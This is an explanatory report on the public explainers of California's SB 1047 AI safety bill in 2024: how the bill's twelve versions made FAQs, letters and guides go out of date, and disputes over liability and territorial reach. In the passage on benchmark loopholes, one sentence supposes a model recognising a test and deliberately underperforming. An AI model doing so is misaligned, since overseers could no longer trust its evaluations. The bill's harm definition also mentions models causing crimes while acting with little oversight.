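# How California's SB 1047 was explained: FAQs, annotated readings and legal commentary in the 2024 debate

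## The bill, its changing text and the people who explained it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

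Between February and September the legislature printed twelve versions of the bill. In those months Wiener's staff, the organisations behind the bill, bloggers, opponents, law firms and the legislature's own analysts published explainers of what it said or would do, ranging from FAQs to line-by-line commentaries. Their writers often contradicted one another. Some of these contradictions were real disputes about how a court would read a phrase, while others arose because the writers were working from different versions. Telling the two apart requires a rough knowledge of the bill and the dates of its versions and explainers.

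### What the final bill required

The definitive source for the bill's content is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text, which is the official copy sent to the governor once both houses agree. Its main duties fell on developers of a "covered model", defined as one whose training used both more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs) and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and the total used in training is the field's usual measure of how much computing went into a model. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in the press release announcing the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that a system at the 10^26 mark would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

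A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), but only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company then became the developer of a new covered model. The bill called copies and lesser modifications "covered model derivatives". From 2027 a state department, the Government Operations Agency, would reset the operation thresholds by regulation. It could not alter the dollar figures, which would change only with inflation.

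The bill's duties all concerned "critical harm", which had a high threshold. The text lists chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties. It also lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale also counts if a model causes it while acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause covers other grave harms of comparable severity. The text excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of software to which the covered model made no material contribution. The bill did not address biased hiring software or ordinary deepfakes.

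Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled; critics called it a kill switch. The word "controlled" is hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, allow for later modifications and decide when to shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the state Attorney General could ask for the full one.

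A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. Reasonable care is the negligence standard in tort law, roughly the care a prudent person would take in the same position. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

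After release, the bill required the developer to review its safeguards every year and, from January 2026, to pay for a yearly independent audit. The developer also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first release and every year after that. It had to report a safety incident, such as theft of the model's parameters, within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

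The bill let the Attorney General sue for injunctions, damages and, where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, penalties based on the cost of training. It protected employees who reported problems to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner from retaliation, even when the model in question was too small to be covered. Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations, and a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though the consortium would start work only if a later budget funded it.

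### How a California bill moves

Senator Scott Wiener was the bill's author, which in California means the legislator who carries it. A sponsor there is an outside organisation that proposes a bill and works for its passage. The introduction release from Wiener's office lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California, an economic-policy group. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists Wiener as the sponsor, which follows congressional usage but merges two roles that are separate in California.

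SB 1047 went first to two Senate policy committees, Judiciary and then Governmental Organization, which examine a bill's substance. Because it would cost the state money, it then went to the fiscal committee, Appropriations, which put it on the "suspense file", a list of costly bills that the committee holds and decides together on one day. The full Senate voted next. The Assembly then repeated the process with its own committees (Privacy and Consumer Protection, Judiciary and Appropriations) and a floor vote. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again on whether to accept the changes.

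A bill's wording can change at almost any stage of the legislative process. The author can request amendments before a hearing, a committee can make them a condition of approval, or members can adopt them on the floor. SB 1047 went through ten rounds of amendments: four from the author, five from committees and one on the Assembly floor. Each round produced a new official print that replaced the previous one.

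Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills that reached him at the end of the session, according to CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce. He vetoed nearly 16 per cent of the roughly 1,200 bills passed that year, by CalMatters' (2024) count. In his veto message on SB 1047, which the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quotes, he objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

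### Twelve versions

The dates and votes below come from the legislature's record, as copied in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. When a committee ordered changes to the bill, the amended text appeared a day or more after the committee's vote.

| Date of print or vote, 2024 | Stage | What changed, or what that text was used for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Safety duties above 10^26 FLOP; Attorney General enforces; CalCompute; pricing rules for cloud companies and frontier developers |
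| 20 March | Author's amendments | The text that Senate Judiciary analysed and heard |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary's amendments (9–0 on 2 April) | The words "in 2024" leave the definition of a covered model |
| 16 April | Author's amendments | "Require" becomes "authorize" for the "positive safety determination", a developer's advance finding that a model lacks dangerous abilities |
| 30 April | Author's amendments | The text that went to Senate Appropriations |
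| 16 May | Senate Appropriations' amendments (5–0) | The text that the Senate passed 32–1 on 21 May |
| 5 June | Author's amendments | The text that reached the first Assembly committee |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy's amendments (8–0 on 18 June) | The "limited duty exemption", which spared a developer most duties for a model it could show to lack dangerous abilities, goes |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary's amendments (9–1 on 2 July) | Text now in print has a Frontier Model Division (a state office to receive filings), certification under penalty of perjury, and audits from 2028 |
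| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations' amendments (11–3 on 15 August) | The Division and the perjury clause go; reasonable care replaces "reasonable assurance", an earlier standard defined as less than full or practical certainty |
| 22 August | Assembly floor amendments | The last change of wording before the final votes |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
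| 3 September | Enrolled | Final print; it reached the governor on 9 September |
| 29 September | Vetoed | |

Opposition grew along the way. The Senate's "no" votes rose from one in May to nine in August.

Sources disagree even on vote counts and dates. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the members by name, 48 for and 16 against. Wiener's press release of the same day, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives 49–15, and Fortune (2024) reported 41–9. The Journal is the most reliable of the three. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat house, so Fortune's figure may be a count taken while the roll was still open. Dates differ for a similar reason. Accounts that place the major August amendments on the 15th use the date of the committee's vote, but the official print kept the old wording for another four days.

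A larger problem than these small errors was that amendments could make an accurate sentence about the bill false. On 5 April, CalChamber (2024), whose parent body opposed the bill, told readers that it would require developers to make a positive safety determination before they started training. This matched the official wording at the time. The marked-up print of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced "require" with "authorize", and by late June the exemption built on the same idea was gone too. Anyone quoting the Chamber in July would have been describing an outdated version of the bill.

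Every print of the bill includes a digest by the legislature's lawyers, and Plural Policy's page *Scott Wiener* preserves the digest of the 3 July version. Under that version, a developer had to certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, the crime of wilfully swearing to something one knows to be false. A critic who wrote on 1 August that developers faced perjury charges for false certifications was therefore right. The same claim was wrong on 1 September, because the final bill asked for a statement of compliance to the Attorney General and had dropped both the perjury clause and the Division. Not every amendment favoured developers. A supporter who reassured companies in July that audits were more than three years away would have been wrong by August, when the bill set a start date of January 2026.

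Outdated explainers also stay online. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put a notice of the September veto at the top of a note whose body begins with the 2 July committee vote. A reader who finds the page through a search sees the September date above a description of a version that the legislature rewrote before the veto.

Some explanations also described changes to the bill before they appeared in print. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the 18 June hearing, describes the bill "as proposed to be amended", with changes that appeared in an official print only on 20 June. Anyone who compared the analysis with the printed bill on the day of the hearing would have found mismatches, even though the analysis was correct.

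Readers can date a loose copy of SB 1047 by the number at the foot of each page. The legislature numbers successive prints of a bill downwards from 99, so the introduced bill is number 99, the 16 April print is 96 and the enrolled bill is 88.

The repeated rewriting also left numbering problems in the final text. Its section numbers jump from 22604 to 22606. The penalty clause for auditors cites paragraph (6) of the audit provisions, which covers the developer's duty to publish the audit report, but the ban on misrepresentations by auditors is in paragraph (7). This is probably because provisions were renumbered during the amendments, and it could lead a careful reader of the enrolled bill to the wrong provision.

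### Who did the explaining

Few legislators can have learned the bill's contents from debate. CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a page in the news organisation's database of hearings, lists 55 minutes of discussion in the Assembly's privacy committee, 42 in its judiciary committee, 15 on the Assembly floor and two in the Senate's final vote. Most of the explaining happened on paper. Wiener's office and the sponsors issued the official case as an FAQ, a section-by-section summary and letters answering particular opponents. Independent supporters wrote long guides that argued over what individual phrases would mean in practice. Critics published readings that focused on the clauses they thought most harmful. Legislative staff wrote committee analyses, which members receive before a hearing, and similar reports for floor votes. The record lists eleven of these documents before the veto, including two for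 the Assembly floor, dated 21 and 23 August, because the text changed on 22 August. Law firms wrote for clients who wanted to know whether the bill would reach them, and policy institutes wrote for people who follow legislation professionally. Staff analyses routinely state in the heading which version of the bill they describe, but other writers did not have to say which version they had read.

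## The official case: the FAQ, the section-by-section summary and Senator Wiener's letters

The official explanations of SB 1047 appeared on a campaign website, safesecureai.org, which had an FAQ, an overview of the August amendments, three letters from Senator Wiener and one from a sponsor. In August the campaign also issued a section-by-section summary of the rewritten bill.

None of these documents names the site's operator, but their bylines show who contributed. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote the amendments overview. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, signed the fourth letter. In effect the site was a joint outlet for the bill's author and at least two of its three sponsors. They worked together until the end, when Senator Scott Wiener's office printed the sponsors' statements, Calvin's first, in *Senator Wiener Responds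 to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The site is therefore good evidence of what the bill's backers wanted the text to do, but weaker evidence of how a court would have read it.

People outside the campaign used the site as a reference. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, cited Wiener's first letter in a footnote to its letter of 8 August on the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, prepared the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) for reporters. It listed the FAQ as further reading beside the bill text of 19 August, although the FAQ and that text conflicted.

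### An FAQ from several versions

SafeSecureAI's undated FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, is written for readers new to the bill. It starts with a list of highlights, followed by ten short answers, some of which begin with a simple yes or no. It names no opponents. Objections appear as questions a founder might ask, and the answers are mostly reassurance with little detail. For example, the answer on government approval is that developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release and don't have to wait for any agency. The enrolled bill also had no approval step.

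Other answers did not stay as accurate. A copy saved in January 2026, more than a year after the veto, combines provisions from several stages of the bill.

| What the FAQ tells readers | When that was accurate | The enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights: the bill covers models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost more than $100 million | From June | The same, plus models made by large-scale fine-tuning |
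| Answers: it covers models above 10^26 FLOP "and other models with similar capabilities" | Until May | No similar-capabilities test |
| Developers disclose their precautions to the Department of Technology | In the March print, which put the Frontier Model Division inside that department | Developers report to the Attorney General |
| Cloud companies and frontier developers must offer transparent pricing | Until the print of 19 August | No pricing rules |
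| Duties apply to models "self-assessed to be risky" | Until the print of 20 June | Duties apply to every covered model |
| A new advisory council supports open-source AI | Still in the 3 July print | One open-source seat on the Board of Frontier Models |
| Developers of derivative models have no new duties | Until May, as Wiener then described the bill | A company that fine-tunes above both thresholds becomes a developer |
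| The bill creates CalCompute | In the introduced print | A consortium plans it if a later budget pays |

Several other documents help to date parts of the FAQ. The answer on CalCompute repeats a phrase from the bill as introduced, in which the California Legislature described a cluster for research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large models. The same answer takes its line about startups, researchers and community groups from the February press release by Senator Scott Wiener's office. The reference to the Department of Technology comes from the version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed for its April hearing.

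The highlights are newer. On 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener still described the bill as covering models above 10^26 FLOP "or those with similar capabilities". By 1 July he was saying that a model had to meet two conditions. But the highlights also limit precautions to models "assessed to be risky", which seems to refer to the limited duty exemption that the legislature removed on 20 June. If so, the highlights match only the 5 June version of the bill, which was current for 15 days. Someone apparently revised the top of the page in June and left the older answers below it.

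The old answers were probably already on the page in August, when the Future of Life Institute sent reporters there, since nobody had a reason to add provisions to an FAQ after the legislature had dropped them.

A careful reader could have spotted the problem without opening the bill, because the page gives two definitions of a covered model. In August, it made sense to trust the highlights on the size threshold and check everything else against the current text of the bill. Not all of the errors helped the campaign. The phrase "similar capabilities" made the bill look broader than it was and could have worried a startup whose cheap model performed as well as an expensive one, while "self-assessed to be risky" made the bill look narrower. The answer on open source was stricter than the enrolled bill. It allowed release only if tests showed that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities,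 whereas the bill let a developer release a model with those capabilities as long as no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

### What the August documents added

The campaign had better explainers by mid-August. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin set out the changes that the Assembly's fiscal committee had just approved and said the official text would follow within days. For many items he gave the old rule, the new one and the complaint that had prompted the change. He wrote, for example, that the uniform price schedule had been removed because startups and larger companies had objected to unintended consequences. Another page on the campaign's site continued to present the pricing rules as a benefit of the bill.

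Calvin's overview also covers changes that made the bill stricter, including binding rules for auditors and the publication of safety protocols. Earlier texts had excluded harm caused by publicly accessible information. The August text limited this exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so harm from a weapon that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers could now count. Calvin explained this effect accurately, using the virology example, but his heading for it, "Other Clarifications", can mislead because the change extended what a developer could be held responsible for.

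The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* is unsigned. A time stamp in the file's web address corresponds to 19 August, the day the amended bill appeared in print. The summary follows the bill's section numbers, which makes the two easy to compare. Open argument appears only in a closing list of "important points". Most of the summary restates the bill, but a few passages interpret it, and the layout does not mark which ones.

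The most important case is "reasonable care", which the bill never defines. The summary gives the usual negligence definition and adds that tort law already requires such care of everyone. This is fair, but it omits the guidance that the California Legislature put in the enrolled bill. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison could have mattered a great deal, because a developer with weaker precautions than its rivals would have found it harder to show reasonable care. Calvin's overview mentions some of these factors. The summary defines "unreasonable risk" as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is circular and would not help a developer decide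 whether to release a model.

The summary's reading of causation goes further beyond the text. The bill excludes harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or "materially enable". According to the summary, this often means in practice that judges would ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", without which the attacker could not have done the same damage. The bill does not contain that test, so this is a prediction about courts. "Materially enabled" may well be broader. If a model saved an attacker six months on a weapon that he could eventually have built without it, the developer might escape liability on a strict but-for reading, while a prosecutor would argue that six months of help is material. Calvin's example is safer because his attacker could have managed just as easily without the model. Neither document deals with the more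 difficult case, in which the model helps an attacker who could eventually have succeeded alone.

There are plain slips as well:

- In the passage on computing clusters, the summary says "developer" where the bill puts the record-keeping duty on the cluster's operator.
- The closing list of who has obligations omits auditors, although an earlier paragraph describes fines for them.
- The entry on cyberattacks mentions a model that gives precise instructions and leaves out a model that carries out the attack itself.

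None of these would have changed a legislator's vote, but because of them a lawyer could not safely have relied on the summary in place of the bill.

### From invitation to rebuttal

Wiener dated his open letter 20 May, the day before the Senate passed the bill. He addressed it to AI developers in general and asked anyone who read only one thing in it to read his offer to work together. He wrote that more than three months remained for amendments, that his staff were available and that he was planning a town hall. He then wrote that the bill did not ban hazardous capabilities, ban the training or release of any model, require a licence or let private citizens sue. He named no critics and distinguished good-faith concerns from inaccurate posts on social media. He also listed harsher ideas he had turned down, including automatic liability for damage and a state licence for releasing frontier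 models.

In the same letter Wiener acknowledged concerns that the bill's current wording could burden small developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models. Six weeks later he could point to amendments that responded to these concerns, including a $100 million minimum for training from scratch and a separate threshold for heavy fine-tuning.

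Wiener assured developers that they were "in the clear" if they tested a very powerful model and found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities. This was roughly true in May because of the limited duty exemption. Amendments in June removed the exemption, so even the developer of a harmless covered model had continuing duties.

Wiener addressed his second letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Y Combinator had organised a letter from startups against the bill, and a16z had launched a website called stopsb1047.com, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Wiener replied on 1 July, the day before the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing. He quoted their claims, headed the first three sections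 "False claim" and answered each claim in turn. The best-known exchange was about whether the perjury clause could send developers to jail.

The label "false" suited some of these claims better than others. Readers can check the bill to see whether a clause creates a criminal penalty, but the claim that the bill would undermine innovation in California was a forecast, which Wiener could dispute but not show to be false. Further down, under the heading "Inaccurate claims", he answered the complaint that the 10^26 threshold was arbitrary by writing that he understood the concern and appreciated hearing it. He answered the charge of vagueness by saying that any wording could be improved and that the firms should send alternatives. Both replies were reasonable, but the heading did not fit because the complaints were policy objections.

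Wiener also made a small mistake. Y Combinator had warned that the designation "frontier model" might reach ordinary software, such as a search algorithm, and he replied that the bill did not use the term. But the bill's title referred to frontier models, and he mentioned its Frontier Model Division a few paragraphs later. He was still right on the substance, since the legal category was "covered model" and its size threshold excluded ordinary software.

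Wiener still asked both firms for detailed proposals, which he said he had not received. Fortune (2024) reported on 15 July that he compared the fight to the one between the gangs in *West Side Story* and said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

The third letter was to a member of Wiener's own party, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She had written to him on 7 August, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). His reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), has seven numbered sections under neutral headings and nine footnotes, which cite press reports, company documents and draft federal guidance. He wrote that he "respectfully" disagreed, that some of her claims were factually inaccurate, and that he had first heard of her concerns when her letter arrived.

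This reply explained more than the July letter did. Lofgren had objected that the bill neglected present-day harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener explained that Sacramento usually takes up proposals one at a time, while Congress often bundles them, and listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature. He disputed her remark that SB 1047 was moving quickly, noting that it had passed four policy committees, one fiscal committee and one floor vote. The legislature's record confirms that count. He acknowledged that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, had not issued final guidance on testing, but said it had published a detailed draft in July.

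Gandhi wrote the last letter on the site, although it reads like part of Wiener's series. *Setting the Record Straight* replies to a group of House Democrats from California who had asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter dates from 15 August, according to the file address in a footnote to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, and Gandhi replied the following week. He called their intervention "frankly surprising", wrote that their arguments echoed industry talking points and urged them to retract their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill. He cited a poll in which 77 per cent of likely California voters supported the bill.

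Gandhi was also less careful than Wiener. The House members had claimed that the bill would make developers follow NIST guidance that did not exist. Gandhi wrote that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had released guidance in July. The July document was a draft, as Wiener had correctly said. Gandhi was right about the requirement, because the bill said that developers "shall consider" such guidance. But SafeSecureAI's FAQ, on the same website, made the same mistake as the House members by saying that developers of risky models must "follow guidance" from NIST.

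### Did the bill reach any developer doing business in California?

All three of the later letters state that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Wiener made this point on 1 July in reply to Y Combinator, which had written that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden and that innovation would therefore leave the state. He added that the state's privacy laws applied in the same way. He repeated the point to Lofgren in August, and Gandhi repeated it to the House Democrats.

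On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer answered the July letter in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that nothing in the statute required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other contact with the state to be covered.

Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording. The enrolled text defines a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, and a "person" can be an individual, a company or almost any other nongovernmental body. Neither definition mentions a place, and neither does the section that sets out the developer's duties. The only geographical limit that affects those duties is in the definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state". That limit narrows one category of harm but does not affect who must comply. The legislature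 probably did not delete a doing-business clause at the last minute, because Andreessen Horowitz was writing about the 3 July print and Calvin's list of the August changes does not include such a deletion.

The comparison with privacy law weakens Wiener's claim, because the California Consumer Privacy Act has the kind of clause he described and SB 1047 had none. The privacy act defines a covered business partly as one that does business in the state.

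Andreessen Horowitz then concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of California. This does not follow from the missing clause, because a definition with no territorial limit, taken literally, covers a developer anywhere in the world. The firm's argument depended instead on the presumption that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. One case it cited for this, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), concerned employees' work in other states, which suggests that a court would look at where the regulated activity took place. A laboratory that moved its head office to Texas but kept offering its model to Californians would still have been acting in California, so the bill's pre-release duties might well have applied to it. The pre-training duties would have been harder to enforce against a company that trained its models in Texas.

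The firm's arguments were also in tension. In the same letter, it argued that SB 1047 unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, which is easier to argue about a law that reaches companies in other states than about one that companies can escape by moving.

The bill's text has no headquarters test, which supports Wiener's statement that headquarters did not matter. He also said that doing business in California brought a developer under the bill. He presented this as a description of the text, but it was a prediction, or perhaps an intention. Even if he was right, it answered only part of the objection. The House Democrats had also warned that companies might stop releasing models in California, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union over its rules. Gandhi answered that leaving the world's fifth-largest economy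 would make no business sense, but that is an argument about incentives, which the bill's wording cannot settle.

One more phrase in the definition of "developer" could have settled the question of reach. Wiener had the firm's letter more than two weeks before the 19 August print, and the Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August. Neither he nor Gandhi answered the point about the text when they repeated the claim that month, and the bill went to the governor without the phrase.

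## Long guides by independent supporters

Only guides from outside the campaign quoted the bill, interpreted it and explained the interpretation in one place. The longest were by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as "Zvi". He read the entire bill in February, again for a question-and-answer post on 2 May, and again for a guide on 20 August, and supported it each time. He wrote independently, though Wiener, the bill's author, answered a question from him about federal law for the May post.

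### From the clause to the summary

In the February post, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section and commented on whatever struck him as odd or weak. Most of his comments were about loopholes. The bill as introduced let a developer treat a model as safe if it would score below certain existing models on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. He gave four reasons to distrust this rule. A developer could sabotage its own scores, or an earlier developer could have inflated the scores used for comparison. The model might recognise the test and underperform. The forecast of its scores, made before training, might be wrong. The benchmarks might not measure the dangerous abilities at all.

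He also looked for overreach. He worried that the pricing rules might stop cloud companies from making deals of any kind, and he called CalCompute "a terrible idea". In the rest of the post, he responded to Dean Ball, an early critic of the bill.

By August, Mowshowitz had a more elaborate procedure. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he quoted in full the requirements that apply before training and restated each one in ordinary English. He then condensed the restatement to six points and then to four, warning that the four-point version was "lossy", meaning that it dropped detail. He finished with two points: developers set out reasonable safety procedures in advance, and later carry them out. Readers could stop at any level of detail or return to the bill's own words.

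Reading the bill this closely helped him distinguish its definitions from its duties. The bill defined a safety and security protocol so loosely that, he joked, Meta could submit one declaring that it laughed at safety. That document would meet the definition but not the next section's requirements for what a protocol must contain.

After going through the clauses, Mowshowitz listed thirty objections under separate headings. He labelled nine of them "False Claim" and three wholly or partly "Moot". The "Moot" label suited a bill that kept changing, because it showed readers that an objection had once applied to something in the bill. For example, warnings that the Frontier Model Division would go looking for things to regulate were moot because the legislature had just abolished it. Wiener's July letter had no category for moot objections.

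### The rule for computing clusters

One of the bill's least discussed clauses imposed "know your customer" duties, the identity checks familiar from banking, on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. Mowshowitz gave the clause a single sentence in February, then worked through it in detail in August.

The clause applied to a set of machines that could be used for training AI, were joined by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model covered. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of the theoretical capacity.

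Before selling enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number. It had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model and do so again before each sufficiently large use. It also had to keep the customer's IP addresses, show its records on request and be able to shut the work down.

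Mowshowitz thought these requirements were cheap and probably inevitable. The main objection he had heard was that identity checks are a federal task. He replied that the federal government was then handling them only through an executive order by President Biden, which he thought had about an even chance of disappearing within months. He added that nothing would change wherever federal rules already required the checks, which assumes that the state and federal paperwork would match.

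In his discussion of enforcement, he also found a weakness on the safety side. An operator that broke the rule faced a fine of up to $50,000 the first time and $100,000 after that, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. He wrote that these fines were small next to training runs costing over $100 million, so a company might simply decide to pay them. Later, when discussing objections, he conceded that the clause could have been a separate bill.

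So his full view of one clause is spread over several parts of a very long post, and a cloud company's lawyer who read only the section on clusters would have missed the fines. The short versions at the top mention only standard identity checks on large customers and leave out the power to shut down a customer's work. The California State Assembly's June committee analysis included that power in a one-sentence description of the same clause.

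### What he asked for and what he conceded

The May post collected every objection Mowshowitz had seen in a week of heated argument on Twitter and Substack, including replies to his request for them. He rejected most of them but accepted that the drafting had two serious problems. He explained both in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a condensed version for the magazine *Asterisk*.

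Mowshowitz objected that a company could retrain someone else's model without limit and leave the original developer responsible. He proposed a cut-off at 25 per cent of the original training compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. He also objected to the test for whether a model had enabled a catastrophe, which compared a person using the model with a person who had no covered model at all. Once such models were ordinary office tools, almost any complex task would be harder without one, so he wanted the comparison to allow for covered models already established as safe. In the longer post he also asked for smaller changes, such as adjusting the $500 million damage threshold for inflation.

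The 5 June version of the bill included a form of all three. The next day, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the 25 per cent rule was essentially the fix he had suggested. MultiState's legislative-tracking newsletter used his explanation of the rule in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. It's hard to say how much credit he deserves for the change, because Wiener had already said on 20 May that he was reconsidering the definition, and at least one other supporter had proposed the same percentage before the amendment appeared.

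The title of the June post refers to a different change, the new $100 million minimum and the end of the similar-capabilities test. Mowshowitz pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so the models exempt for costing less than $100 million would become more powerful every year. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips. He granted that the practical loss might be small, since the leading companies would soon spend far more. In August he presented the $100 million minimum as the first thing readers should know about the bill, and he mentioned the worry about falling prices only under the last of the thirty objections.

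Mowshowitz made other concessions in August. He wrote that the yearly audit was the first requirement that one could reasonably say imposed real costs that would not otherwise be necessary. He estimated those costs using his own prediction market, where traders gave an 81 per cent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, or half a per cent of the minimum training cost. But he described the market as very lightly traded, so the figure is little better than a guess.

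The *Guide* ends with three reasons he considered good ones for opposing the bill. A person might not believe in catastrophic harm from AI, might reject nearly all regulation on principle, or might think that negligently enabling a catastrophe shouldn't stop a company from deploying its model. Few opponents would have described their own view as the last of these. A few lines later he makes a more useful concession, that compliance might cost more and achieve less than he believed.

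### Would a court read it that way?

Readers' most persistent complaint was that Mowshowitz was too sure how courts would interpret the bill. Its list of critical harms ended with a general clause covering other grave harms of "comparable severity". In the May post, he argued that this clause could not cover just any $500 million loss, because that would make the specific categories before it pointless. Courts do reason this way, but a reader replied that having an argument for an interpretation doesn't make the text clear, and that nobody had defined severity.

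In August another reader imagined Governor Newsom trying to use the same clause against a chatbot that produced misleading political images. When someone offered to bet that the courts would stick to the text, the reader switched to the weaker prediction that the new Board would issue guidance about misinformation. Developers only had to consider such guidance, so it could have influenced them without making them liable.

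A reader commenting on *SB 1047 Is Weakened* objected to a phrase that Mowshowitz had described as a technical fix. The June text counted damage done by a model acting autonomously if the conduct would be a crime for a human "with the necessary mental state". The reader said that almost anything is a crime given some mental state, and feared that in the first test case, perhaps after a mass shooting, someone would argue that the AI should have guessed the user's motive. The August text specified intent, recklessness and gross negligence, and required that the model act with limited human oversight.

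Mowshowitz was vulnerable on this point because he told critics who exaggerated the bill to read its text, but relied on judges to be sensible when the text itself looked troubling. In February, he complained that critics wrongly assumed that the state enforces every law as written. Under the heading "False Claim" in the *Guide*, he discussed the idea that companies could split up a fine-tuning job to stay under the threshold. He called this a reasonable worry, then predicted that a court would see through the trick, which is likely but not certain.

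One reader noticed that the *Guide* did not address what would give California jurisdiction over a model trained in Texas on the cluster of a Texas company with no Californian employees. Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz had disagreed about much the same question that month.

### Two shorter versions

The *Asterisk* article made Mowshowitz's May reading accessible to people unlikely to finish the original. Scott Alexander, of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, then summarised both in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He sorted the objections into "dumb" and reasonable ones and offered bets on what would happen if the bill passed. He expected, for instance, that no big AI company would leave California.

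| | Mowshowitz in *Asterisk* | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Explained at length | Never named; only its effect appears |
| Rule for computing clusters | Absent | One footnote |
| Whistleblower protections | Absent | Absent |
| CalCompute | Absent | The same footnote |
| Drafting changes | Two, with details | Asks for clearer wording in several places |
| Objections treated as reasonable | The two drafting problems, mainly | Eight, most of which he then answers |

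Both writers covered only what people were arguing about. Alexander said he was ignoring the cluster rule and CalCompute because nobody had expressed much of an opinion on them. This is sensible in a contribution to a debate, but it meant a reader could finish either piece without learning that the bill protected whistleblowers.

Condensing the text also introduced errors. The first paragraph of the *Asterisk* article describes companies taking steps to "guarantee" the safety of their models, a stronger term than the "reasonable assurance" Mowshowitz describes further down. He also wrote that developers could "apply for" a limited duty exemption, which sounds like asking an agency for permission, but developers certified the exemption themselves.

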